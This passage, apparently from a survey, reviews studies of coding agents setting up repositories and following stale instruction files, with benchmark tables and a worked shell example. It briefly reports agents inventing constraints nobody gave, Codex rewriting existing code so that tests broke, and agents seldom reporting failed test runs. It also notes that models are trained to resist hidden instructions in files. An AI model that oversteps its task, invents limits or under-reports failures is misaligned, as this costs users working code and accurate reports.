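The table shows how often OSS-Build-Agent built every program file that the human experts listed for a repository. Without retrieval, the agent had only the README.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
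|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.1% | 67.6% |
| o3-mini | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 53.0% (mean of three runs) |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 57.4% | 34.2% |

Retrieval helped the two weakest models by about 15 percentage points and three stronger ones by only 2 to 4 points. The smaller gains could be due to chance, since GPT-4o's three runs ranged from 45.6% to 58.8%. Qwen3 Coder did much worse with retrieval, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because a model specialised in code is worse at understanding documentation.

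Putting the correct instructions directly into o3-mini's prompt raised its score from 63.1% to 68.2%. Better retrieval could therefore have added about five points, but nearly a third of the builds failed even with the right instructions.

Zhang and colleagues examined o3-mini's failures by hand and found that missing packages and version mismatches were the most common cause, often because the agent had too little information about which versions a project needed. In other cases the agent gave up after a few attempts, or kept to one build system when the project offered a second. Sometimes it wrote a plausible command but invented options or put them in the wrong order.

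Tests on popular projects can overestimate how well agents build software. CompileAgent built 89% of the projects in a benchmark of well-known projects, which averaged over 8,000 stars each, but only about 50% of those in Build-Bench. Well-known projects tend to have better documentation, and a model may also have memorised their build steps from its training data.

### Do instructions written for agents help?

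An instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` could solve much of this problem by putting the right commands in one place. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories had an `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in their top-level folder in October 2026. Instructions can still be scattered across the two files. Of the 2,388 repositories with both, most use one to point to the other, but 598 have separate content in each. By default, Claude Code reads `AGENTS.md` only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md`. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that adding a private `CLAUDE.local.md` also makes Claude Code skip `AGENTS.md` without notice.

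Two controlled studies in 2026 found no clear effect of instruction files on agents' success rates. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) had four agents fix bugs and add features. The first set of 300 tasks came from popular Python repositories without instruction files, and the second set of 138 came from 12 lesser-known repositories with instruction files written by their developers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. Model-generated instruction files lowered success rates by about 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while the developers' files raised them by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

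The agents followed the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. The files seem to have made little difference mainly because they repeated information already in the repository. The generated files helped slightly when Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation, which is when a file should help most. Success improved by 2.7% on average for the three agents they tested this way.

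*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared runs with no instructions, with the full `AGENTS.md` in the prompt, and with reference pages that the agent could open when needed. The study covered 288 runs on 17 tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without instructions and 55.6% with either `AGENTS.md` or the reference pages. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without instructions, 56.9% with `AGENTS.md` and 52.9% with the reference pages. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Khatri estimates that a study of this size would miss even a 30-point difference more than 40% of the time.

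In one repository, however, the file may have saved time. The `AGENTS.md` of opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Khatri noticed this only after the planned analysis, and the result comes from five tasks. Khatri also cites Lulla and colleagues (2026), who found that `AGENTS.md` files reduced running time and the amount of text that agents produced. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that a short command specific to the repository can be worth including because it prevents failed exploration.

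Neither controlled study measured repository setup. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared a working environment before each task, and Khatri restricted the agents' network access. Khatri concluded that the agents failed because they made coding mistakes, not because they lacked facts about the repository. Missing facts could well matter more during setup, since undocumented commands were the main cause of Installamatic's failures. A line such as `poetry install --all-extras` in an instruction file would have told the agent what it was missing on NoneBot2.

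The closest evidence on setup comes from BootstrapAgent, which saves a working setup for later agents as a folder of scripts, with notes on problems and repairs. With these files, the median time Claude Code needed to set up a repository fell from 346 to 250 seconds, and its median total token use fell by 41%. The paper's abstract gives smaller savings of 22.3% in time and 25.9% in tokens. Some of the saving may not come from the instructions, because Fu and colleagues also mention reused build files and partly prepared environments. Creating the folder took a median of 24.6 minutes per repository, so at about 97 seconds saved per setup, recovering that time would take roughly 15 later setups.

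Such files also need upkeep because agents tend to follow them even when they are wrong. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90.1% of agents' choices followed an instruction file that conflicted with the existing code.

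## Outdated and incorrect instructions

An agent can find the right section of the right file and still fail because the instructions there are wrong. Some instructions were never correct. Others worked until the developers renamed a setting, moved a folder or dropped support for an old version of Python. Compilers and tests usually reveal code broken by such a change, but nothing tests the prose in a README, so developers often don't notice that it is out of date.

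*Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) gives an example from glog, Google's logging library. A project wiki page explained how to install glog on Ubuntu 14.04 using a build setting called `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE`. On 1 June 2018, a developer renamed the setting to `DGLOG_GFLAGS_NAMESPACE` in the code but not on the page. When Tan and colleagues eventually reported the mistake, the maintainer deleted the page.

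### How often documents are out of date

Tan and colleagues wrote a program called DOCER to search for such leftovers automatically. It picks out names that look like code, such as those of functions and settings, from a project's README and wiki. It then looks for each name in the current source code and in the version from when the developers last edited the document. A name counts as outdated if only the older version contains it.

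In 2022, 28.9% of the most popular GitHub projects had at least one outdated reference, excluding projects whose documents contained no names that DOCER could match to the code. Only 3.9% of all references were outdated, but those had been wrong for 4.7 years on average. Among Google's own projects, which are mostly smaller, 5.4% had an outdated reference. Tan and colleagues also checked the full history of 800 popular projects and found that 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some point. That figure is probably too high, because it includes cases where developers deleted many source files and later restored them.

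DOCER raises false alarms. When Tan and colleagues told 15 Google projects about references it had flagged as outdated, four teams agreed, four said the documents were fine and seven had not replied. In one false alarm, a build setting had disappeared from the source code but still mattered to users with several versions of Python. DOCER also misses many real errors because it looks only for names that have disappeared from the code. It would not catch a README that gives the wrong Python version, or a command that still exists but no longer installs everything.

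Instruction files have the same problem, although most are much newer. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran DOCER on the instruction files of 356 repositories and flagged outdated references in 23.0% of them. The flagged references made up 1.3% of those that DOCER could check. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references by hand, and only 32 were clearly outdated. On the other hand, the method could not detect outdated references that developers had added after the first version of a file.

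Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked whether the files and folders named in instruction files exist. They examined 41,090 paths from 3,346 projects and reviewed a sample of the missing ones by hand. They estimate that 2.2% of the paths in instruction files were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs. About 56% of the errors in instruction files had been there from the start. Some of these paths belonged to a planned layout that nobody built, and others seemed to be invented.

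Ghimire and Damian also tracked paths that were initially correct, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time 2.6% went stale, typically about 20 days after they were written. Developers or their agents corrected or removed 61% of the stale paths, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

Documentation can lag behind the code even in busy projects with many maintainers. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library in 2026, but an instruction file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

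These rates are low for any single reference, but a setup can depend on a dozen instructions, and one wrong command may stop it. The rates also cover names and paths in general, and none of the three studies measured how many READMEs contain an installation command that no longer works.

### EnConda-Bench: setting up from a faulty README

In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents notice and repair wrong instructions. They built their benchmark, EnConda-Bench, by adding errors to correct READMEs. Because they know what is wrong with each README, they can score an agent's diagnosis and proposed repair as well as its finished setup.

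The benchmark uses 323 repositories, mostly from earlier benchmarks whose setups people had already checked. Annotators tried the setups by hand and removed repositories with faulty READMEs or incomplete dependencies. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote faulty versions of the remaining READMEs, with two errors in each. They changed as few lines as possible and labelled each error with one of six types, a description and the correct repair.

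| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependency installation | A system library is missing from the list of things to install |
| Command usage or syntax | The README gives `bob build`, but the project uses GNU Make |
| File path or missing file | The name of the folder that holds the images is wrong |
| Logical order | The README installs packages before creating the virtual environment they belong in |
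| Version compatibility | The README lists Python 3.6 as supported, but the project needs 3.8 or later |
| Other | An essential explanation is missing or unclear |

Some of these errors were harmless, so Kuang and colleagues filtered them out. They had GPT-4.1-mini turn each faulty README into a setup script, told it to follow the text exactly, and ran the script in a container. If the setup still worked, they discarded the error. They chose a weak model because a stronger one might have corrected the mistake without saying so. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each remaining error appeared in the README and would block the setup, and whether its label and recorded repair were right. Human reviewers then reviewed the errors that remained and agreed with the model 98.5% of the time.

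This process left 1,230 READMEs with two errors each. Kuang and colleagues split and combined these errors to make READMEs with one to more than ten errors. The final benchmark has 4,201 READMEs and 9,471 errors, an average of just over two per README. At most 2,460 of the errors are distinct, since many appear in several READMEs.

An agent receives the repository, a container with basic software and the faulty README. Its prompt includes an instruction to look for errors and a list of the six types, which is more warning than an agent would normally get. The agent returns a setup script and a list of errors with suggested repairs. GPT-4.1-mini compares the error descriptions and repairs with the recorded answers. The script passes if it builds the environment and the project's tests run correctly.

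The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4, the model used to reach the best setup rate. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the agent reported.

| Harness | Error type (F1) | Correct description | Correct repair | Working setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single request) | 50.8 | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| Installamatic | 53.8 | 50.7% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
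| SWE-agent | 58.2 | 52.4% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenHands | 60.1 | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 60.6 | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

Repo2Run, which returns to the last working state when a command fails, set up more than twice as many repositories as OpenHands with the same model. Its advantage came from repairing errors, and it was no better than OpenHands at describing them. Both harnesses also reported many errors that weren't there. Repo2Run found 77.5% of the real error types, but only about half of the types it reported were correct.

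Even Repo2Run produced a working setup only half as often as it suggested a correct repair. Kuang and colleagues found several reasons for this. Many READMEs contained more than one error, and the agent had to repair them all. Sometimes it suggested the right command but left it out of the script. It could also introduce new faults, particularly when it edited the script many times.

An agent can be much less likely to repair every error in a README when there are more of them. If it has a 47.3% chance of repairing each error, and the repairs are independent, its chance of repairing two is 0.473 × 0.473, or about 22%. This is close to Repo2Run's actual rate of 22.9%, but the match is largely a coincidence. The READMEs don't all have two errors, and the repairs are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that understands a project well will probably repair both. A suggested repair may also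 never reach the script, and a setup can fail for reasons unrelated to the README. For the other rows of the table, the same calculation gives 8% to 13%, while the actual rates were 3.1% to 10.6%.

Models also recognised wrong commands more easily than wrong paths, which they can often detect only by comparing the README with the rest of the repository. They overused the "other" category, which gives little help with the repair. Longer answers generally described the errors better, but they were not consistently associated with more working setups.

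EnConda-Bench tests agents on errors generated by language models, which may differ from those in real READMEs. The benchmark includes about equal numbers of the first five error types by design, so their counts don't show how often each occurs in practice. Kuang and colleagues changed only the README, so the manifest and other files still held the correct information. In a neglected project, several files may be out of date together. However, human experts rated the tasks about as difficult as those in benchmarks of unaltered repositories, with an average of 3.95 out of 5 compared with 3.78 to 4.08.

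The results also come from older models. Kuang and colleagues presented the benchmark at a conference in 2026, but they tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models would probably do much better.

### A stale test command in pyflow

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models with stale instruction files. Both had agents change existing code rather than set up a repository, and they measured different kinds of harm.

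*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studies real stale instructions from three projects. One project is pyflow, which analyses Python code without running it. Its `AGENTS.md` gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. In July 2026 the developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`. They edited `AGENTS.md` twice after that but left the old command in place.

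Mehtiyev and colleagues put eight small bugs into pyflow, one at a time, and asked Claude Code to fix them. The instruction file contained either the stale command, the correct command or no command. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each tried every bug five times with each version of the file, for 240 runs in all.

With the stale command, agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The folder no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and exited with an error. The agents usually hid this error by accident because they piped the output to `tail` or `head` to shorten it. The shell then reported the exit code of `tail` or `head`, which was zero, instead of pytest's. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the repair ran no tests.

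The agents eventually noticed the stale command, and they fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs with each version of the file. A benchmark that counts only successes would therefore have shown no harm. However, Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls per task with the stale command and 5.8 with the correct one. This difference is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

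No agent corrected an instruction file or suggested correcting the stale line in any of the 732 runs across all three projects, so every later session may run into the same problem. In pyflow, the agent mentioned the missing test folder in its final message in only 20 of the 78 runs that had used it.

The results from the other two projects suggest that a stale instruction matters only when the task depends on it. In aghub, a Rust project, the instruction file named an old folder as the place for a certain kind of code. Agents used that folder in 55 of 80 runs, including nearly all the runs where the bug report was vague about where to look. In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the file named an old location that none of the tasks required, and no agent went there in 84 runs.

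Repository setup always depends on installation commands and usually on a test command, so agents are likely to encounter outdated commands. The hidden error in pyflow could also do more harm during setup than during bug fixing, because an agent setting up a repository may rely on the test run alone, while one fixing a bug has other evidence that its repair works.

### Instruction files that contradict the code

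In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu wrote 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file contradicts the coding conventions of the existing code. For example, the file prescribes `print` for status messages while every module uses Python's logging system. The projects cover 16 such conflicts, including how to store amounts of money and how to report errors. For each conflict, the file and the code swap conventions in some projects, so an agent's own preference for one convention could not explain the overall result.

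Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. Of their choices, 90.1% followed the instruction file and 4.2% followed the existing code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only two runs. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote the existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

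In the other half of the experiment, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. They used it to tell the agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if the documentation disagreed, and to report each disagreement. With this sentence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, and Codex stopped rewriting old code. The share of runs that passed all the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

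Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had already reported a similar pattern in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. In 39 trials, agents followed a written standard on every point where it contradicted the code, even when the standard prescribed the worse practice. In a further comparison, agents chose the better practice 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with a wrong one. The existing code showed the better practice in all three cases, so the wrong standard stopped agents from learning from the code.

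Agents are more likely to notice a wrong setup command than a wrong coding convention. A program that uses `print` instead of logging still runs, so the agent receives no error and the mistake stays in the finished code. A command with a wrong path fails at once, and an agent that sees the failure can look for the right path. Results on coding conventions therefore show how readily agents follow incorrect documentation, but they overstate how often a wrong setup command would ruin the final result.

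A misspelt package name in setup instructions produces an error, but an instruction to install an outdated version of a package may succeed and cause trouble only later. Instructions that cause delayed problems are probably more dangerous, because the agent has no reason to doubt them.

Deleting an incorrect line also has different effects for conventions and setup commands. For conventions, Mohammadi and colleagues found that having no standard was better than having a wrong one. In pyflow, deleting the stale command stopped nearly all visits to the old folder but saved no work. Sonnet still needed 7.8 tool calls because it now had to find the right test command itself. It is therefore worth the extra effort to correct a setup command rather than just delete it.

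### Why agents follow documents over code

Xu and Wu think the cause is how the information reaches the model. Claude Code and Codex both put the instruction file into a user message at the start of the session, so it has the authority of an instruction. Claude Code also adds a note telling the model to follow these instructions exactly. The source code arrives later, as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that hidden text on a web page or in a file can't take control of an agent. This protection also gives a stale line in `AGENTS.md` priority over the code it describes.

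The effect of the added sentence fits this explanation, since the sentence reached the model the same way the instruction file did. Claude Code's emphatic note can't be the main cause, because Codex has no such note and followed the file in 93.9% of its choices. However, Xu and Wu did not test what happens when the same text arrives as tool output, and a clear rule about which source to trust might have worked whatever the cause was.

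The explanation also doesn't fully apply to READMEs, because an agent usually opens them with a tool, just as it does source code. An agent may follow a README simply because it contains the only ready-made command in the repository. Similarly, Mehtiyev and colleagues found that agents used a stale path from an instruction file mainly when the task gave them no other starting point. Most README commands work, so it is reasonable to try them first, but it is hard to recognise when to stop trusting them.

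### Giving the code precedence

A sentence like Xu and Wu's is the easiest remedy, because users can add it once without having to find the stale lines. The reports it produces may be just as valuable, since developers can use them to see which lines to correct. Agents in the pyflow study rarely mentioned the problem without such a request.

The sentence has been tried only on projects where the code was right and the file was wrong. But sometimes the file describes changes the developers still want to make. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import others, and found that the existing code already broke at least 33 of them when they were written. One rule forbids imports of MUI, a library of interface components, because the developers are removing it. The code still contained 132 such imports at the time. An agent that gave precedence to existing code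 would probably add more MUI imports.

The sentence would also need different wording for repository setup. Source code shows whether a project uses `print` or logging, but it rarely shows how to install the project. A better rule might be to trust prose less than the manifest, the lockfile and a CI file whose tests currently pass. None of these studies tested such a rule, but it is consistent with the results of Vergopoulos and colleagues, whose agent set up more than twice as many projects from CI files alone as from text files alone.

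### Detecting dead references

Developers can also catch outdated lines before an agent reads them. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) describes a tool, based on DOCER, that runs on GitHub whenever someone proposes a change. If the change would remove the last occurrence of a name from the code while the README or wiki still mentions it, the tool posts a comment listing such names. Developers can prevent false alarms by adding names to an exclusion file. Treude and Baltes point out that the same check works for instruction files.

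Developers may ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Many of DOCER's false alarms come from ordinary English words that happened to appear in older code. Paths are easier to recognise, but a missing path isn't always a mistake, as it may be an example or a file that the build creates. In Ghimire and Damian's samples, only 42% of the missing paths in instruction files and 29% of those in READMEs were real errors. The check is much more reliable when it uses the project's history. Of 32 sampled paths that had once existed and later disappeared, 30 were real errors. A check limited to such paths would miss those that were wrong from the start, so developers also need to check each path when they first write it.

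Newer tools check for more than missing names. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) compares a README with the code and with outside facts, such as the packages a project depends on, each time a developer changes the repository. It then removes likely false alarms and writes a correction. Baek and colleagues report finding 66 errors in READMEs, of which developers have confirmed 44 and fixed 26.

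Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that a harness should warn the model about any path in an instruction file that doesn't exist. They also recommend the shell setting `pipefail`, which makes a failed command count as a failure even when its output goes through `tail`. An agent could also treat "no tests ran" as a failure. Mehtiyev and colleagues did not test these safeguards, but the first two would be easy to add.

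### Running the documentation

A more direct way to test an instruction is to run it. *OxyMake* (2026) describes a program for managing computational workflows. The project's test suite runs 63 code examples from its documentation. If a change to the code breaks an example, the build fails and the developers have to deal with it. The project's ordinary prose, including 109 documentation files, has no such check.

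LHCb, a particle physics experiment at CERN, keeps almost all the code examples for its training material in separate files, according to *Translating LHCb's Documentation* (2026). The lessons in each language take their examples from the same files. A CI server runs the examples and checks that they give the expected results, and it also looks for broken links.

Both projects test examples of how to use software. To test installation instructions the same way, a CI server would have to start from an empty container and run the README's commands exactly as written. Most CI files install the project with their own copy of the commands, so the README can become outdated while the tests still pass. Keeping the commands in one script that both the README and the CI file refer to would remove the second copy. The test would still cover only the systems on which the CI server runs it.

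*ContextCov* (2026) uses a language model to turn the rules in instruction files into small programs that check the code or the agent's actions. These checks can expose a conflict between a rule and the existing code, but they can't show which of the two is out of date, so a check based on an outdated rule will still enforce it.

### Common faults in AGENTS.md files

Some instruction files are also harder to keep correct than others. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes six common faults, collected from 14 advice articles for developers. The researchers looked for these faults in the instruction files of 100 popular projects. They used a language model to find four of the faults and simple counts to find the other two, and one researcher reviewed the model's findings by hand.

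| Fault | What it means | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | The file repeats style rules that an automatic tool already enforces | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | The file has 200 lines or more | 42 | Simple count |
| Skill leakage | The file includes details that only a few tasks need | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
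| Init fossilization | Nobody has changed the file since its creation | 24 | Simple count |
| Blind reference | The file points to a document without explaining what it is for | 16 | 14 |

Two of these faults are closely related to stale text. The 24 files that nobody had changed all belonged to projects that were still being developed, and two of those projects had more than 1,500 later commits. The researchers didn't check whether the files were wrong, and a file can stay correct if what it describes doesn't change. Contradictions are more clearly harmful. The file for Inkline, a library of interface components, gives two different locations for new components, `packages/ui/components` and `packages/components`, and an agent can't tell from the file which is current.

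The other faults mainly make a file longer, which gives developers more lines to keep up to date. The longest file in the sample, from the program javascript-obfuscator, has 1,477 lines and includes a product feature description that would fit better in the README. Contradictions were also more common in long files.

The resulting advice is to keep the file short, state each command once, and review the file whenever the build changes. This seems sensible, but dos Santos and colleagues did not run any agents, so they can't say how much these faults affect an agent's work. For setup, the commands that install the project and run its tests are probably the best place to start, because almost every agent will use them.

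## Wrong paths, missing environment files and settings that do not persist

A correct setup command can fail because the agent runs it in the wrong folder, because the repository lacks a file the command needs, or because a setting from an earlier command no longer applies. All three can produce the message "No such file or directory", but each needs a different fix.

### Why a file is not where the command expects it

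Sometimes a documented path fails because developers have moved the file, as they did with pyflow's tests. Sometimes the command assumes a different working directory (the folder in which the shell runs it). The file may also never have been in the repository, because a build step generates it or a script downloads it.

Many projects read their settings from a file named `.env`. It often holds passwords and keys, so developers list it in `.gitignore` to keep it out of the repository. A newcomer gets a template instead, often named `.env.example`, and has to copy it and fill in the values.

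A few quick commands, run from the repository's top folder, can usually separate these causes.

| Cause | Check | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| The file moved | `git log --oneline -- old/path` | Past changes to a file at the old path |
| The command assumes another folder | `git ls-files '*name'` | The file, in a different folder |
| A build step generates the file | `git check-ignore -v path` | A rule in `.gitignore` that covers the path |
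| Part of the project needs a separate download | `git submodule status` | A minus sign next to that part |
| The file holds secrets | `ls -A` | A template but no `.env` |

The history check doesn't work if the agent downloaded only the latest version of the repository, which is a common way to save time.

The models that Kuang and colleagues tested had more trouble with wrong paths than with wrong commands. The mistake in `pip instal` is visible in the line itself, but checking `pip install -r requirements/dev.txt` requires knowing which files exist and where the command will run. The two categories also overlap. EnConda-Bench counts a command run from the wrong working directory as a command error and an incorrect relative path as a path error, although both can produce the same error message.

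### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to set up a small, invented web service called orders. Its PostgreSQL database is already running in a neighbouring container named `db`. The script `server/migrate.py` creates the database tables, a step known as a migration. The README gives two commands, `python migrate.py` and `pytest`, and the template `.env.example` has one line:

```
DATABASE_URL=postgresql://orders:orders@127.0.0.1:5432/orders
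```

The agent starts in the top folder.

```
$ python migrate.py
python: can't open file '/work/orders/migrate.py': [Errno 2] No such file or directory
$ git ls-files '*migrate.py'
server/migrate.py
```

The file exists, so the agent only has to correct the path. The script then starts but fails with a similar message.

```
$ python server/migrate.py
psycopg2.OperationalError: connection to server on socket
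"/var/run/postgresql/.s.PGSQL.5432" failed: No such file or directory
    Is the server running locally and accepting connections on that socket?
$ printenv DATABASE_URL
$ ls -A
.env.example  .git  .gitignore  README.md  server  tests
```

The empty `printenv` output shows that `DATABASE_URL` has no value. Without an address, the database library looked for a server on the same machine, which led to an error suggesting that PostgreSQL isn't running. An agent that relied on the error alone might install a second copy of PostgreSQL. Here, the agent instead copies the template and loads the copy. In the next commands, `set -a` makes the shell pass the file's values to the programs it starts.

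```
$ cp .env.example .env
$ set -a; . ./.env
$ python server/migrate.py
psycopg2.OperationalError: connection to server on socket
"/var/run/postgresql/.s.PGSQL.5432" failed: No such file or directory
```

If the harness starts a new shell for each command, the same error comes back even though the agent loaded the file correctly, because the variable existed only in the earlier shell. Running `printenv DATABASE_URL` again would show that the value is gone, although `.env` is still there. The agent has to load the file and run the script in one command.

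```
$ set -a; . ./.env; python server/migrate.py
psycopg2.OperationalError: connection to server at "127.0.0.1", port 5432 failed: Connection refused
    Is the server running on that host and accepting TCP/IP connections?
$ pg_isready -h db
db:5432 - accepting connections
```

Now the setting reaches the script, but its value is wrong for this machine. `127.0.0.1` always means the current machine, which here is the agent's container, but the database is at `db`. The agent might then correct the address but forget to rerun the migration before the tests.

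```
$ sed -i 's/127.0.0.1/db/' .env
$ set -a; . ./.env; pytest
E   psycopg2.errors.UndefinedTable: relation "orders" does not exist
$ set -a; . ./.env; psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c '\dt'
Did not find any relations.
```

The likely cause of the test error is the missing migration, because the last command lists the tables in the database and there are none. The error looks like a bug in the project's code, but a bug or an incomplete migration would have been more likely if the list had contained other tables.

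### Settings that vanish between commands

Each running program has its own environment variables and passes a copy to any program it starts. When a shell ends, its variables and working directory setting are lost, but the files it wrote stay on disk. If each command runs in a new shell, an agent can install a tool, add the tool's folder to `PATH` (the list of folders where the shell looks for programs), and still get "command not found" when it tries to use the tool in its next command.

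Harnesses differ in whether a `cd` or an `export` still applies to later commands. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes OpenHands' tools as running each command through `bash -c`, which starts a new shell. Agents are told to use `cd` to reach the right folder first, but this only works if the `cd` is part of the same command. The framework in *Orchestral AI* (2026) can instead keep one shell open, so these settings persist. Its developers chose this because models learned from examples of people working in open terminals.

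A shell that stays open between commands causes the opposite problem when the agent changes folders and then writes later commands as if it had not. *If you find Claude Code struggle with working dir*, a developer's blog post, describes how one `cd` affected every later step in a session and confused the model. The post recommends setting `CLAUDE_BASH_MAINTAIN_PROJECT_WORKING_DIR=1` to change this behaviour. Absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system, are safer because they work whether or not the harness keeps the shell open.

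The working directory can also determine which copy of a package Python loads. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examines failures caused by skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. In 8 cases (6.4%), the skill led the agent to test its work in a different environment from the one used for grading. In one, the agent had to add a file to the repository of openpyxl, a spreadsheet library, but checked its work against a separately installed copy. Printing `openpyxl.__file__` in Python shows which copy Python loaded.

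Dockerfiles make lost settings more likely. Each `RUN` line starts a new shell, and the image stores files but not running programs. A database started with `RUN service postgresql start` therefore stops when that line finishes. An agent may get everything working in its own container and then write a Dockerfile that doesn't reproduce that setup.

Settings that don't persist may partly explain why Pan and colleagues' agent, Graph2Env, had fewer image build failures than Claude Code with the same model. Only 1 of Graph2Env's 200 setups failed because the image didn't build, compared with 22 for Claude Code. Graph2Env records services and environment variables as it works, and it accepts a setup only after repeating it in a new container. Claude Code stopped once pytest could collect the tests in the container it had been changing. Pan and colleagues don't report how many of the 22 failures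 involved a lost setting, and a missing package could also cause a build to fail.

How long a setting lasts depends on where the agent puts it.

| Location of the setting | New shell | Restarted container | Rebuilt container |
|---|---|---|---|
| `export` in a single command | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| `~/.bashrc`, a file of shell settings | Kept if the shell reads the file | Kept | Lost |
| `.env` in the project folder | Kept if something loads the file | Kept | Kept if the folder is outside the container |
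| `ENV` line in the Dockerfile | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The row for `~/.bashrc` matches GitHub's *Persisting environment variables and temporary files*, which covers Codespaces, GitHub's hosted development containers. A shell started with `bash -c` normally doesn't read `~/.bashrc`, so a variable that an agent saves there may not be set in that shell.

Files themselves rarely disappear. *SideKernel* (2026) compares sandboxes, isolated systems where coding agents can run. All five sandboxes that completed its setup tests kept configuration files and installed packages.

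### SetupBench

*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Moghaddam, 2025) tests agents on 93 setup tasks, each starting from a bare Linux system. An agent may have to install packages, resolve version conflicts, set up a database or keep several services running together. The tasks cover seven language ecosystems and five database engines.

According to *Setup Bench*, the instructions published with the tasks, each task has a problem description and a one-line command that checks the result after the agent finishes. In five of the fifteen database tasks, a script changes the system before the agent starts, so the agent can't assume everything is in its usual state.

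Arora and colleagues tested OpenHands with models available in mid-2025. It succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of the repository setup tasks and 20.0% to 53.3% of the database tasks. There were only 15 database tasks, so the second range represents 3 to 8 successes. An efficient person would not have needed 38% to 89% of the agents' actions.

They identified three recurring failures:

- **Incomplete development tools.** The agent installs what the program needs to run but not what developers need to test or change it. Installamatic made this mistake with FastAPI, where pytest was missing.
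- **Invented task constraints.** The agent follows a requirement that nobody gave it. In the orders example, it would do this if it decided that the database had to run in its own container.
- **Changes that do not persist.** The agent's setup works during its session, but a person who opens a new terminal finds that a tool or setting is missing. An `export` with no saved copy has this effect.

An agent can easily miss a setting that does not persist, because its own tests pass. A check in a new shell would expose the problem.

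For *Terminal Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, Bin, Yuan and colleagues reran all 93 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. The model passed 59.1% of them, with one attempt per task and a limit of 80 steps or one hour. This score covers every type of task, so it can't be compared directly with the 2025 ranges.

On average, only 9.0% of the commands that managed packages, services or settings returned an error, although about 41% of the tasks failed. An agent can therefore run most commands without an error and still end up with a broken setup. Bin and colleagues also looked for cases where the agent relied on outdated information or forgot what it had seen, such as using a path that earlier output had shown to be wrong. These mistakes blocked or slowed the work in 19.5% of the episodes that could be judged. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek-V4-Flash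 also judged the episodes and only 50 of the 93 tasks had suitable ones.

Other research also suggests that services are a difficult part of setup. Neurohive's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Leads on Comprehensive Backend Benchmark* describes ABC-Bench, a benchmark in which agents must change a web service's code, configure its environment and start it in a container. The best model solved 63.2% of the tasks, and configuration and deployment caused more trouble than writing the code.

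### Templates and checks at start-up

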